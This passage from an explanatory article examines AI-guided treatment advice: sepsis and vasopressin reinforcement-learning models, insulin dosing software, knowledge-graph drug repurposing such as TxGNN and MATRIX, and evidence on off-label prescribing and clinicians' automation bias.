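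Komorowski and colleagues replied that importance sampling evaluates a policy of giving neither treatment only on the healthiest patients, because it discards everyone who received either one. They added that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the system recommends more vasopressor than physicians gave. This shows that the system had not just learned to do nothing. But in making this argument, they conceded that the scoring method can rate a terrible policy highly by selecting patients with a good outlook. The hospital stays that match a policy using more drugs could still be mostly short and uncomplicated.

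Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and a vasopressor can restore it. If the record for that step shows a normal average pressure and a dose of vasopressor, the algorithm may learn to give the drug to people with normal blood pressure. The developers accepted that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the data available.

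Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the algorithm for keeping blood pressure up as well as for survival months later. The developers had a better answer to this criticism. They pointed out that trials of different blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality, and that treatments that improve a short-term measurement sometimes worsen survival. Gottesman and colleagues likewise warn that rewarding blood pressure alone could teach an algorithm to overdose patients with vasopressors. Using survival as the only reward avoids that mistake, but it gives the algorithm only one piece of feedback for a long series of decisions.

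Jeter and colleagues then built their own version, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended neither treatment through many hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues were right that a single patient, chosen by critics and run through a different model, is weak evidence about the AI Clinician. But learned policies in the 2018 evaluation study showed the same tendency, often recommending minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm recommended options that physicians had hardly ever tried.

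*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) attributes the underlying problem to noise, since common treatments for the severely ill have reliably low estimated values, while rare ones may have high values by luck. Suppose 60% of patients in some state would survive on any of 20 rarely used dose combinations, and the records hold five patients for each. The chance that all five survive on a particular combination is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 is about 80%, and an algorithm looking for the highest value will then choose a combination on which all five survived.

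The AI Clinician's minimum of five occurrences gives some protection, but physicians had chosen the recommended action 5% of the time or less in nearly a third of its states (237 of 750).

The way researchers group patients can also change the advice. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states, trained a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. A physician could not know that another run of the same program on the same data would probably have recommended a different treatment.

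Komorowski and colleagues checked that their model could reproduce ordinary care. They simulated 2.5 million patient courses under the physicians' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This suggests that the model captures what physicians already do, but the AI Clinician's benefit depends on what would happen if they treated patients differently.

The developers wrote in 2019 that the system was "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They have since moved towards testing it in stages. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four clinical hazards in sepsis resuscitation as part of a safety assessment of the AI Clinician. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* page describes a study in two NHS trusts in "shadow mode", in which the software makes recommendations that the physicians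 on duty do not see. MedPath's entry for the next study, *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, describes plans to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units.

In shadow mode, the algorithm recommends doses but patients still receive their usual care. This can expose dangerous advice before it reaches anyone, but it cannot show whether following advice that looks good would save lives.

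### When to add vasopressin

When a policy covers fewer choices, it can differ from physicians' decisions in fewer ways. Norepinephrine is the standard first vasopressor in septic shock, and guidelines suggest considering a second, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide each hour only whether to start vasopressin or wait.

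The rule for starting vasopressin was developed on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested on data from 628 more patients at those hospitals and 10,217 at 227 others. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. In the outside hospitals, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin under the rule, compared with the 31% who received it from their physicians. This is a larger change than the one in timing, although much of the discussion has been about timing. The median start would have been four hours after the onset of shock instead of five.

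The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when physicians' decisions agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, range 0.73 to 0.91). This estimate adjusts for the patient's recorded condition hour by hour, so it is much better evidence than the AI Clinician's dose-matching curves. The rule also did better than simple rules, such as starting vasopressin once lactate passes a fixed level.

However, the result depends on modeling choices that have nothing to do with how vasopressin works. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, or when they weighted every part of the reward equally. In the 628 California test patients, the estimated advantage in reward was 15, with a range from −48 to 129, so that group alone could not show whether the rule was better or worse than the physicians.

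Confounding could also explain the association. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor could account for all of it if the factor were linked to both agreement with the rule and mortality by a ratio of about 1.46. Links of that size are plausible. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, and a more attentive team might start vasopressin earlier and also give better care in many other ways.

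Randomized trials of vasopressin give limited support to the model's rule. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal for critical-care physicians, notes that earlier trials found no significant reduction in mortality. Those trials did not test this rule, and one found signs of a possible benefit in less severe shock, which would fit the model's recommendation to start at lower norepinephrine doses. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* argues that the severity of shock determines outcomes more than any time cut-off, but still considers early vasopressin reasonable for selected patients. The critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that the study does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions.

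Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in clinical settings and then expand nationally, but gives no trial results. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most of the evidence for AI guidance on fluids as retrospective and suitable only for generating hypotheses.

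### Why insulin is easier

People with diabetes also need repeated doses, and the right dose varies from person to person and from day to day. But a physician can see within hours whether an insulin dose was too high or too low, and researchers have tested computer-guided dosing on patients.

Nimri and colleagues (2020), in *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system in youths with type 1 diabetes*, randomized 108 insulin pump users aged 10 to 21. Either decision-support software or physicians at specialist centres guided changes to their doses every three weeks for six months. Glucose was in the target range 50.2% of the time with the software and 51.6% with the physicians, which met the trial's standard for showing that the software was no worse. This is useful because few patients can have a specialist review their doses every three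 weeks.

The evidence for reinforcement learning is thinner. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained a system on hospital records and then tried it on 16 patients. The patients' average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, with no episodes of severe low blood sugar. The trial had no comparison group, and glucose often falls when people with poorly controlled diabetes enter hospital, so it shows that the system was usable but not that it was better than a physician.

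Fast feedback makes old records more useful. As Gottesman and colleagues point out, an insulin algorithm can receive a reward at every step for keeping glucose in range. In the earlier example, only one record in 100,000 matched the policy for all five steps. If each step can be judged separately, the same records contain 500,000 steps, and about 50,000 of them match. This overstates the gain somewhat, because one insulin dose can affect glucose during the next step, but that effect lasts hours rather than months.

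Trials can also be much smaller when each patient provides many measurements. To detect a fall in sepsis mortality from 20% to 18% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 12,000 patients, each of whom contributes one outcome. A glucose sensor takes hundreds of readings a day from each person, so a trial of 108 people could give a fairly precise answer.

Physicians can correct an insulin algorithm without understanding it. If glucose drops too low after a dose, they can treat the patient and reduce the next dose, and if this happens to many patients, the hospital can withdraw the software. But when a patient with sepsis dies three weeks after a series of eighteen dosing decisions, nobody can tell whether any of those decisions was wrong.

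Blood pressure responds to a vasopressor within minutes, faster than glucose responds to most insulin, but better blood pressure does not reliably mean a better chance of survival. Glucose is a more trustworthy guide because long trials have linked good control to less damage to the eyes and kidneys. But the two insulin trials, which measured glucose over days or months, were too short to show whether patients avoided this damage.

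## Suggesting approved drugs for unapproved uses

Insulin lowers glucose in nearly everyone, so an insulin algorithm only has to find the dose, whereas the gout drug suggested for the woman with heart failure may do nothing for her heart. Researchers call the search for new uses of existing drugs "drug repurposing". In *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) estimate that about 30% of FDA-approved drugs later gained another approved use. Most of these uses were discovered by chance. Thalidomide, developed for morning sickness, became a treatment for a complication of leprosy and later for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

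Computer models can search more systematically for unapproved uses of approved drugs. Some score drug–disease pairs on a map of biomedical knowledge, and others compare outcomes in patient records. A physician can also ask a language model for suggestions.

### How a graph model scores a pair

A knowledge graph records facts as a network. Its nodes are items such as drugs, diseases and proteins, and its edges are relationships between them, such as a drug acting on a protein. Huang and colleagues built their model, TxGNN, on a graph with 123,527 nodes and about eight million edges. The graph covers 7,957 drugs, some still experimental, and 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no listed treatment. Its edges include 9,388 indications (accepted uses of a drug) and 30,675 contraindications (diseases in which physicians should avoid a drug).

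TxGNN first gives every node a random list of numbers. It then updates each list by adding an average of the neighbouring nodes' lists, with separate adjustable weights for each kind of relationship. After a few rounds, a drug's list reflects the proteins it acts on and the diseases linked to those proteins.

To score a drug for a disease, the model multiplies the two lists number by number, applies a weight to each product, adds everything up to get a sum *S*, and converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

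score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*S*)).

Real lists are long, but suppose each has only two numbers: 2 and 1 for the disease, 1.5 and −1 for the drug, and 1 and 0.5 for the weights. Then *S* is 2 × 1.5 × 1 + 1 × (−1) × 0.5 = 2.5, and the score is 0.92.

Huang and colleagues trained the weights on real links from the graph, labelled 1, and on sampled pairs with no recorded link, labelled 0. They trained the model first on every kind of relationship and then only on links between drugs and diseases.

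Rare diseases have few links of any kind in the graph, so the numbers that represent them contain little information. TxGNN therefore combines these numbers with those of similar diseases, which share genes, symptoms or other neighbours. The share that comes from similar diseases is 0.7e^(−0.7*n*) + 0.2, where *n* is the number of links the disease has. This share is 90% for a disease with no links, 55% for one link and 22% for five. This lets the model rank drugs for a disease that nobody has ever treated, but the ranking depends mostly on whether the diseases it picks as similar really are.

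Other graph models use different data. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug research and development* describes deepDR, which combines ten networks covering drugs, diseases, drug targets and side effects, and GDRnet, which arranges drugs, diseases, genes and anatomy in four layers.

The largest effort is MATRIX, run by Every Cure, an American nonprofit that the immunologist David Fajgenbaum co-founded in 2022. ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, funds the project. Every Cure's *Matrix Project* describes a pipeline that merges data sources into one graph, trains models on it and produces a table of about 60 million drug–disease pairs, each with a "treat score", for physicians to examine. Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* puts the number of possible pairs at 75 million, and the total depends on how finely one divides diseases.

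### What the score means

A high score means that the pair resembles the recorded treatments in the graph. It is not the probability that a patient will get better. On its *MATRIX* page, ARPA-H promises researchers a view of "the probability of efficacy" across all drugs and diseases. Every Cure more accurately warns, on the page where it publishes the scores, that they indicate "biological plausibility, not repurposing potential" and are for research only.

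A model like TxGNN can give a high score to a drug that is unlikely to work for a disease, because of how the model is trained. Suppose its training set contains one false drug-disease link for every real one, and 90% of the training pairs scoring around 0.9 are real. Those odds of 9 to 1 hold only where half of all pairs are real. If only one untested pair in 10,000 works, the odds for a pair with the same score are about 9 to 10,000, or less than a 0.1% chance of working. A pair scoring 0.99 would have about a 1% chance.

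The labels are also a problem, because training treats a drug-disease pair with no recorded link as a failure, even if nobody has ever tried it. Any undiscovered treatment in the training sample is therefore labeled a wrong answer, and a model that fitted the sample perfectly would reject it.

TxGNN would also give the gout drug the same score for every person with heart failure, whatever their age, kidney function or other medicines. Huang and colleagues hope to add patient data later, and they acknowledge that predicted drugs need extensive screening for safety, efficacy, dose and timing. Plausibility alone isn't enough to choose which drugs to pursue. Penn Medicine's *Drug Repurposing Impact Project* combines it with factors such as unmet medical need and economic feasibility in a priority score, and users can change the weight of each.

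### Testing a model on what is already known

Researchers usually test these models by hiding some known treatments and checking whether the model recovers them. Hiding drug–disease pairs at random makes the test too easy, because a model can succeed by copying treatments between related diseases. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model trained on data linking an antidepressant to depression has to predict whether the same drug treats obsessive–compulsive disorder. Copying doesn't help with a disease when related diseases have no treatment either. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026) acknowledges that its own random split of drug uses risks overestimating performance for this reason.

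On a random split, TxGNN's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.913, compared with 0.873 for the best earlier method. *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing* (2025) describes this measure, broadly, as the average probability that a prediction is correct. But the score depends on the share of test pairs that are real. Random guessing would score 0.5 if half were real and 0.0001 if one in 10,000 were, so 0.913 does not mean that 91% of TxGNN's new suggestions would work.

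Huang and colleagues then hid every treatment for the test diseases, which is much closer to the real task. TxGNN outperformed the next best method by a relative 19%. When they hid whole groups of related diseases, along with some of the biological links, its advantage ranged from 0.5% to 59.3%. This is good evidence that TxGNN is a better model than the other methods tested, but comparing models cannot show how often any of them finds a new treatment.

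The researchers also ran a smaller test that came closer to that question, using ten drug approvals made after their data's cut-off date. TxGNN generally ranked the new drugs favourably, but placed only two in the top 5% for their disease. If it ranked all 7,957 drugs, the top 5% is a list of about 400. Random ranking would put at least two of the ten there about 9% of the time, so this result is weak.

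Huang and colleagues also compared TxGNN's suggestions with the records of 1.27 million adults in a New York health system. They measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more often a drug appeared with a given disease than with other diseases. TxGNN's top new suggestion for each disease averaged 2.26, against 1.09 for drugs in the bottom half of its rankings and 2.92 for approved uses. Physicians were therefore already prescribing many of the suggested drugs to patients with the disease, either to treat it or to treat some other condition.

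That is some evidence of plausibility, but it measures what physicians do, not whether patients benefit. For Wilson's disease, the model's first choice was deferasirox, which appeared with the disease very often in the records. But the researchers cite as support evidence that deferasirox may clear iron from the liver, and the metal that builds up in Wilson's disease is copper.

TxGNN can show the chain of links behind a suggestion. For a rare disorder of water balance, it suggested amyl nitrite through a path that runs from one gene to heart failure, then to a second gene, which the drug targets. A physician can look for mistakes in such a path, but the links have no direction, so a drug that worsens a disease by acting on a related protein would have much the same path as one that improves it.

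In a pilot study, twelve clinicians and scientists each judged 16 of the model's predictions. They were right 54% of the time when they saw only the score and 79% when they also saw the path. But 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so someone who accepted all of them would have been right 75% of the time.

### Why most flagged pairs would be wrong

Even a very accurate model will mostly produce false leads if pairings of a drug with a disease it treats are rare. Nobody knows how rare they are, but in TxGNN's graph, about one in 14,500 possible drug-disease pairs is a known treatment.

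Suppose one in 10,000 of Every Cure's 75 million pairs works, or 7,500 in total. Suppose also that a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a hundredth of the rate in the earlier hospital-admission example. The model would flag 6,000 of the working pairs and about 75,000 of the others, so its positive predictive value would be 6,000 out of 81,000, or about 7%. The table gives this value for other base rates.

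| Share of pairs that work | Working pairs | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged pairs that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 75,000 | 60,000 | about 75,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,500 | 6,000 | about 75,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 750 | 600 | about 75,000 | 0.8% |

At the middle rate, half of the model's flags would be right only if it wrongly flagged no more than one pair in 12,500. Tests on known treatments don't show that a model performs that well on unknown ones.

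A 7% chance would still be much better than one in 10,000, and it might be excellent for a laboratory choosing what to test next. But a physician deciding what to prescribe today needs much better odds, unless the patient has very little to lose. Researchers can raise the odds by considering only the highest-scoring pairs and having people with medical training check them. Every Cure's staff review more than 1,000 pairs a month, so 81,000 flagged pairs would take them nearly seven years.

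### Imitating a trial with patient records

Researchers can use patient records for a more direct check, comparing heart-failure patients who already take the gout drug for gout with those who don't. In the careful version of this comparison, called target trial emulation, they first write down the trial they would like to run, including who could join, which drugs they would compare, when follow-up would start and what outcome they would count. They then find patients in the records who fit that design.

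The start of follow-up matters more than it might seem. Imagine 1,000 people newly diagnosed with heart failure and a drug that does nothing. In the first six months 100 of them die. Half of the 900 survivors then start the drug, and 20% of both halves die over the next 18 months. A careless analyst who sorts everyone into "took the drug" and "never took it" gets these results:

| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
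|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| Never took it | 550 | 190 | 35% |

The drug seems to prevent more than 40% of deaths because patients who died early never had the chance to start it. An emulated trial would count deaths in both groups from six months onward and show that 20% of each group died.

Errors of this kind helped make metformin, a diabetes drug, look like a cancer treatment. In 2012 Suissa and Azoulay showed that many of the favourable studies had mishandled time in this way. Goodwin and colleagues later randomized 3,649 women with early breast cancer to metformin or a placebo. They reported in 2022 that metformin made no difference to how long women with the most common type of tumour lived free of invasive disease.

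Confounding remains even when the timing is right. Fang and colleagues (2021) used a network model to pick sildenafil (Viagra) as a candidate for treating Alzheimer's disease, then checked insurance records covering 7.23 million Americans. People who took sildenafil had a 69% lower rate of Alzheimer's. But men who seek treatment for erectile dysfunction may be healthier and more active than other men their age. In 2022 Desai and colleagues compared people taking sildenafil or a similar drug for high blood pressure in the lungs with people taking a different kind of drug for the same condition. The two groups had almost identical rates of dementia. The hazard ratio was 0.99, with a range of 0.69 to 1.43, which is consistent with a modest effect but not with a 69% reduction.

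The two routes had agreed on sildenafil, which shows that agreement proves little when one of them is biased. Searching through many drugs also produces more false positives. If researchers emulate trials of 400 ineffective drugs and apply the usual threshold for statistical significance, about ten will look beneficial by chance.

### Asking a language model

The quickest way to get a suggestion is to ask a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Yan and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for the most promising existing drugs for Alzheimer's disease and checked its top ten suggestions in two sets of American health records. Metformin, simvastatin and losartan were associated with a lower risk of the disease.

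All three were already familiar to Alzheimer's researchers. In a trial published in 2011, simvastatin did not slow the disease in people who already had it, although this doesn't rule out a preventive effect. A language model tends to repeat what people have written about, which makes it useful for recovering neglected ideas. It is also hard to test, because researchers can't easily hide a known treatment from a model trained on most of the medical literature.

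Text does contain information about treatments, though. In Huang and colleagues' tests, BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, was the best of the models compared with TxGNN at predicting treatments for seven of nine groups of related diseases. The approaches are also being combined, as Every Cure now uses Google's Gemini models within MATRIX.

### Baricitinib for COVID-19

Baricitinib, a tablet for rheumatoid arthritis, is the clearest case of a computer-assisted suggestion that later helped patients. Richardson and colleagues proposed it for COVID-19 in a February 2020 letter to *The Lancet*, after scientists at the London company BenevolentAI searched the company's knowledge graph for approved drugs that might stop the virus from entering lung cells.

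The researchers looked for drugs that block AAK1, a protein that helps cells take in material from outside. The graph contained 378 such compounds, of which 47 were approved medicines and six blocked the protein strongly. Some of these were cancer drugs with serious side effects. The researchers favoured baricitinib because an ordinary dose might be enough to block AAK1 and the drug also reduces inflammation.

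Large randomized trials followed, all in hospital patients.

| Trial | Patients | Deaths within 28 days, baricitinib | Deaths within 28 days, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8% | 13% |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12% | 14% |

In ACTT-2, where everyone also received the antiviral remdesivir, patients given baricitinib recovered in a median of seven days instead of eight, but the difference in deaths could have been due to chance. COV-BARRIER missed its main goal of keeping patients from getting worse, but clearly fewer patients died on baricitinib. RECOVERY, a much larger trial in which most patients were already taking steroids, found a smaller benefit of about one fewer death for every 50 patients. Its size makes this the best estimate. The FDA authorized emergency use in November 2020 and gave full approval in May 2022.

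A graph search pointed to baricitinib, a drug that saves lives, and trials confirmed this unusually fast because the pandemic provided thousands of patients. But this is weak evidence for trusting black-box suggestions in general, because the researchers could explain their choice in a few sentences and people picked the final drug from a short list. Their main reason for choosing it, that it would keep the virus out of cells, may also have been wrong. Other anti-inflammatory drugs, such as dexamethasone and tocilizumab, also reduced deaths from COVID-19, so baricitinib probably worked mostly by reducing inflammation.

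Plausible candidates also failed. Hydroxychloroquine had slowed SARS-CoV-2 in laboratory cells, and physicians prescribed it widely in early 2020. In the RECOVERY trial, 27% of patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who did not.

### Recoveries in single patients

Rare diseases seldom have enough patients for trials on that scale, so the evidence for graph models there is mainly individual cases. The best known is that of a man with Castleman disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own organs. He had tried every available treatment, and his doctors were preparing him for hospice. Fajgenbaum's team found a match with adalimumab, an arthritis drug that blocks the inflammatory protein TNF.

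According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn used an AI tool matched a patient’s rare disease*, the match between a TNF blocker and Castleman disease scored 0.83, close to the 0.87 and 0.89 of two known treatments. Scientists already knew that TNF blockers affect certain genes and that Castleman disease involves those genes, but nobody had connected the two facts. The patient was still in remission two and a half years later.

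A remission that long in someone that ill is fairly strong evidence that the drug helped him. Castleman disease can flare up and subside, and he had received other treatments before, but for the timing to be a coincidence, he would have had to improve greatly just when he started the drug.

The other famous case is harder to credit to a model. In January 2024, Joseph Coates was on life support with POEMS syndrome, a rare blood disorder that was shutting down his organs. He improved within a week of starting three drugs normally used for multiple myeloma, and four months later he was well enough for a stem-cell transplant. Every Cure says in an article about its methods that its platform identified the drugs. But according to its 2025 annual report, Coates's girlfriend contacted Fajgenbaum, who suggested the drugs to the doctor over a weekend. The report contrasts such personal rescues with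 the systematic searching that Every Cure now does.

Both accounts could be partly true. But a specialist could have had the idea without a graph, because POEMS syndrome and myeloma both arise from abnormal plasma cells, and the annual report itself describes the two conditions as similar. Fajgenbaum has found other treatments without one. He has Castleman disease and has been in remission for more than 11 years on sirolimus, a transplant drug he chose after studying his own blood in a laboratory.

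Even undisputed recoveries cannot show how often a model's suggestions fail, because nobody reports the total number of attempts. Suppose physicians try one model's suggestions on ten patients and another's on 100, and five patients recover in each group. If physicians write up only the recoveries, readers see five successes for each model, although half the patients recovered in the first group and only one in twenty in the second. Readers also don't learn about patients whom the drugs made worse.

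A register that enrolled every patient before treatment and recorded the score and the outcome would supply the missing total at little cost. It would be useful even without a control group. If most patients with a reliably fatal illness recovered, that would be strong evidence that the treatment worked, and if almost none did, other physicians would know not to expect much from it.

### Programmes and trials in 2026

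Every Cure entered 2026 with a long list of ideas and a short list of programmes. The numbers in its annual report fall quickly at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible drug–disease pairs | 75 million |
| Pairs assessed so far | about 8,000 |
| Medical reviews | 99 |
| Detailed reviews | 16 |
| Endorsed by its scientific council | 11 |
| Active programmes | 9 |

About one in 900 of the assessed pairs became a programme. This ratio doesn't show how often the model was wrong, because the reviewers also consider how many patients need a treatment and whether a study is feasible. The model may not have suggested all nine programmes, since Every Cure also takes ideas from physicians, researchers and patients.

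The programmes range from laboratory work to educating physicians about well-supported treatments. Two concern the use of lidocaine, a cheap local anaesthetic, to reduce the recurrence of cancer after surgery. An Indian trial that Badwe and colleagues published in 2023 had already supported this use. They randomized about 1,600 women with breast cancer to surgery with or without lidocaine injected around the tumour. After five years, 87% of the lidocaine group were alive and free of disease, against 83% of the others. If lidocaine becomes routine, most of the credit will belong to that trial. A search that draws attention to a neglected trial could still help patients a great deal, since no company stands to profit from promoting a generic anaesthetic.

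Every Cure hopes to advance treatments for 15 to 25 diseases by 2030. Its contract with ARPA-H calls for at least 30 candidates to enter laboratory or clinical testing.

A more direct test of the predictions is under way elsewhere. In February 2026, Cures Within Reach (2026), a nonprofit that pays for repurposing trials, announced funding for six trials of drug–disease matches that AI models had predicted. It named the three in rare conditions, all due to start later in the year:

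- a diabetes drug for patients with reduced consciousness, at Casa Colina Hospital in California
- a seizure drug for DeSanto-Shinawi syndrome, a genetic disorder of development, at the Mayo Clinic
- an anti-nausea drug for CLIFAHDD, a severe childhood disease, at the University of Texas in San Antonio

The Mayo Clinic team found its drug with the Biomedical Data Translator, a government-funded knowledge graph. Cures Within Reach planned to choose more trials by late 2026. Researchers will learn something about six drugs from the six results, but little about how often such predictions work, especially because people chose the most promising ones. They will at least know of every attempt, including those that fail.

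### Matching cancer drugs to tumours by rule

Cancer medicine has a much larger record of off-label prescribing based on a predicted match. Physicians sequence a tumour's DNA, find a mutation and look up a drug that targets it, usually one approved for a different cancer. In Price's terms this is explicit medicine, not black-box medicine. It resembles a graph suggestion because the physician relies on a biological link, with little or no evidence from patients with that particular cancer.

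SHIVA, a French trial that Le Tourneau and colleagues published in 2015, tested such a set of rules. The researchers screened 741 people whose advanced cancers had stopped responding to standard treatment. They randomly assigned 195 people whose tumors had a matching alteration to receive either the drug that the rules picked or a treatment that their physician chose. The cancer progressed after a median of 2.3 months with matched drugs and 2.0 months without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Severe side effects were somewhat more common with the matched drugs (43% versus 35%).

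Defenders of matching reply that SHIVA used crude rules, gave only one drug at a time, and included several weak drugs. These objections are fair, and some matches have since proved very effective. But a plausible mechanism was not enough in SHIVA, even though experts had thought each rule reasonable and understood the biology far better than anyone understands a TxGNN score.

The Drug Rediscovery Protocol (DRUP), a Dutch study, groups patients by drug, tumour type and mutation. It treats eight people in each group and adds 16 more only if at least one of the eight benefits. In 2019, van der Velden and colleagues reported that 34% of the first 215 patients had benefited, meaning their tumours shrank or stayed stable for at least 16 weeks. The study had grown to more than 1,600 patients by April 2026, when the DRUP researchers reported again in *Nature*.

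DRUP has no randomized comparison group. Some slow-growing tumours stay stable for 16 weeks without any effective drug, so the 34% probably includes people whom treatment did not help. But unlike reports of single recoveries, the DRUP researchers also counted the patients who got no benefit, about two-thirds of the first patients.

The University of California San Diego's I-PREDICT trial tailored treatment more closely to each patient. UC San Diego Health's *Personalizing Cancer Treatments Significantly Improve Outcome Success* (2026) reports that 210 patients received 157 different drug regimens, including 103 pairings that nobody had tested before. Physicians started at low doses, and the new combinations did not cause more severe side effects than standard therapies. Patients whose drugs matched their mutations most closely did best.

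The title overstates what this design can show. A tumour with two mutations is easier to match closely than one with ten, and it may be less aggressive, so the closely matched patients could have done better on any treatment. Jason Sicklick, who led the study, owns stock in CureMatch, which sells software for choosing cancer drugs. UC San Diego Health describes the results as groundwork for a randomized trial.

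I-PREDICT averaged 1.3 patients per regimen, too few to show whether any one combination works. Price foresaw this difficulty with advice tailored to very specific patients. One way around it is to test the whole method in a trial, as SHIVA did.

### How off-label prescribing usually turns out

Past off-label prescribing gives some idea of what to expect from suggestions with little supporting evidence. Radley and colleagues (2006) used a 2001 survey of office-based American physicians to study 160 common drugs. They estimated that 21% of prescriptions of these drugs were off-label, around 150 million that year, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support.

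Uses that lack supporting evidence seem to be associated with more harm, although a drug may still work for a use that nobody has paid to study. Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed 46,021 adults in Quebec whose physicians recorded why they prescribed each drug and why they stopped it, so the researchers could count how often physicians stopped a drug because of an adverse event.

| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 patient-months | Adjusted rate compared with approved use (95% range) |
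|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | 1 |
| Off-label, strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |
| Off-label, without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |

Off-label use backed by strong evidence, which included at least one randomized trial, was about as safe as approved use, so the label matters less than the evidence. Off-label use without strong evidence had about nine more adverse events per 10,000 patient-months than approved use, or one more for every 90 patients treated for a year.

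Some of the difference may arise because people who receive poorly supported drugs have often tried the standard ones already, and they may be sicker or more sensitive to side effects in ways that the adjustment missed. Physicians might also stop a drug sooner if they had doubts about it. Still, the study is large, and the pattern has a straightforward explanation. Without trials in the new group of patients, nobody has worked out the right dose or learned who should avoid the drug.

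For the woman with heart failure, the gout drug would belong in the last row of the table, no matter how high its score, and her physician could be held liable if it harmed her. Adalimumab's success in a dying man and baricitinib's success in a pandemic don't make this drug more likely to help her.

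## What physicians do with advice they cannot check

The physician cannot tell from the screen whether the gout drug is a discovery or a mistake, or why the algorithm ranked drug A above drug B. Following a suggestion can be a mistake, and so can rejecting it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when the evidence or one's own judgment should have led one to reject it. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice, is called under-reliance.

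### Why an accurate model may not help

Suppose each of 1,000 patients would do better on one of two drugs. A physician working alone picks the better drug for 750 of them, and a model picks it for 850. When the physician sees the model's choice, she follows it in 80% of the cases where it is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong.

| | Physician follows | Physician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
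| Model right | 680 | 170 | 850 |
| Model wrong | 90 | 60 | 150 |

Together, the physician and the model choose the better drug for 740 patients, 680 because she follows good advice and 60 because she rejects bad advice. The model alone would choose correctly for 110 more patients, and the physician alone for 10 more. She has some ability to spot errors, since she rejects bad advice at twice the rate she rejects good advice. But most of the advice is good, so her rejections turn 170 correct choices into wrong ones and correct only 60 errors.

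If *m* is the model's accuracy, *a* the share of good advice that the physician accepts and *b* the share of bad advice that she accepts, the pair's accuracy in a choice between two options is

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *b*).

If the physician's habits stayed the same, a model that was right 95% of the time would raise the accuracy of physician and model together only to 78%. The two together are more accurate than the model alone only if more than half of the physician's rejections are right, and here 60 of 230 were. A hospital can seldom work out that share for treatment decisions, because nobody learns how patients would have done on the drug they didn't get.

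Following every suggestion would have been the best policy in this example, but it would be a bad one for untested uses of drugs. If only 7% of a graph model's flagged drug–disease pairs work, as in the earlier calculation, a physician who rejects them all is right 93% of the time. The formula also weights every mistake equally, although one dangerous dose can matter more than several slightly inferior ones.

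### Deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how clinicians respond to bad advice. The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two cases without a model and six with a model's ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

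One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had based its rating on. With the biased models, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

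Clinicians were right 73% of the time without a model. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% ranges.

| | Rating alone | Rating with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

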